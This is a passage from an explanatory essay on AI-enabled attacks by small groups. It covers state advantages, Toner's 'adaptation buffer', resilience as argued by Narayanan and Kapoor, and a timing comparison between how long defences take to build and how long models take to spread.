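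The better reply to the idea of equalization is that states and large companies have AI too, and more of it. The largest data centre can run tens of thousands of times as many copies of a strong model as a small group could. A government can use that capacity to search for flaws in its own software, read intercepted messages and trace money. In surveillance and policing, where quantity matters a great deal, AI seems likely to strengthen the state against the small group, as Orwell thought the aeroplane and the radio had done. Extra copies help a defender less when an attacker needs to succeed only once, or when the defence requires physical work that models can't do by themselves, such as vaccinating a population.

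A group can also gain influence without bargaining, by provoking its enemy. Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, surveillance and limits on distributing models, which would hold back American companies to China's benefit. Governments may well react that way. The small group would have a large effect but would not control it, and a frightened government usually restricts such groups more than before.

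### Preparing for models that will spread

If nobody can keep a capability scarce for long, governments can use the time before it spreads to make it less dangerous. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed this in 2025 in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling, so governments that tried to deny access would have to control more and more people, who would need less and less equipment, and their controls would become more intrusive. To use the buffer, governments need only notice a dangerous capability early and spend the following months on defences.

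Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose nonproliferation because it is hard to enforce, concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed if one of those companies fails. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm from any source. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would put the main defences where the harm occurs, in spam filters and secure software, rather than inside the model.

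Resilience also helps with the bargaining problem. If backups let a ministry recover in two days instead of two months, *D* falls, and so does the price a gang can demand. The same backups help after a fire. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly recommends that governments identify and build the response abilities they would need across many possible crises. Most governments prepare for the threats they rank as most likely, but experts disagree about the pace of AI by orders of magnitude. The paper supports "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a safeguard once a model crosses some threshold, but notes that companies set different thresholds and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

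Suppose a defence takes *T* months to build, open-weight models lag the frontier by *L* months, and a group then needs *W* months to turn the model into an attack. A defence begun when the capability first appears will be ready in time only if *T* is less than *L* + *W*. For a flaw in widely used software, *T* may be a few weeks, which is easily short enough, at least for owners who install the patch. Vaccines take longer. In the 2020 pandemic, the first thoroughly tested vaccines received authorization about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, the fastest vaccine development in history, and producing enough for most of the world took another year or more. With *L* at four to seven months, a vaccine would be late unless the laboratory work alone took the group most of a year.

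Judging by the Active Site trial, novices might well take that long, but trained people with better models would take less time. Governments can shorten *T* by starting before any model has the capability. Stocks of protective masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks work against many diseases, including natural ones, so nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous or when. These measures reduce the damage from an epidemic but don't prevent it, and they cost money even in years without one.

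Resilience cannot protect the centre of a city from a nuclear explosion, and no adaptation buffer would help in Bostrom's world of easy bombs. Toner's approach and Narayanan and Kapoor's therefore work best against cyber attacks, where defenders can repair the damage and learn from it, and worst against an attack that kills on a large scale the first time anyone succeeds. For that kind of attack, denying people the physical inputs is still worthwhile even when it only delays them, because each month of delay adds to *W*.
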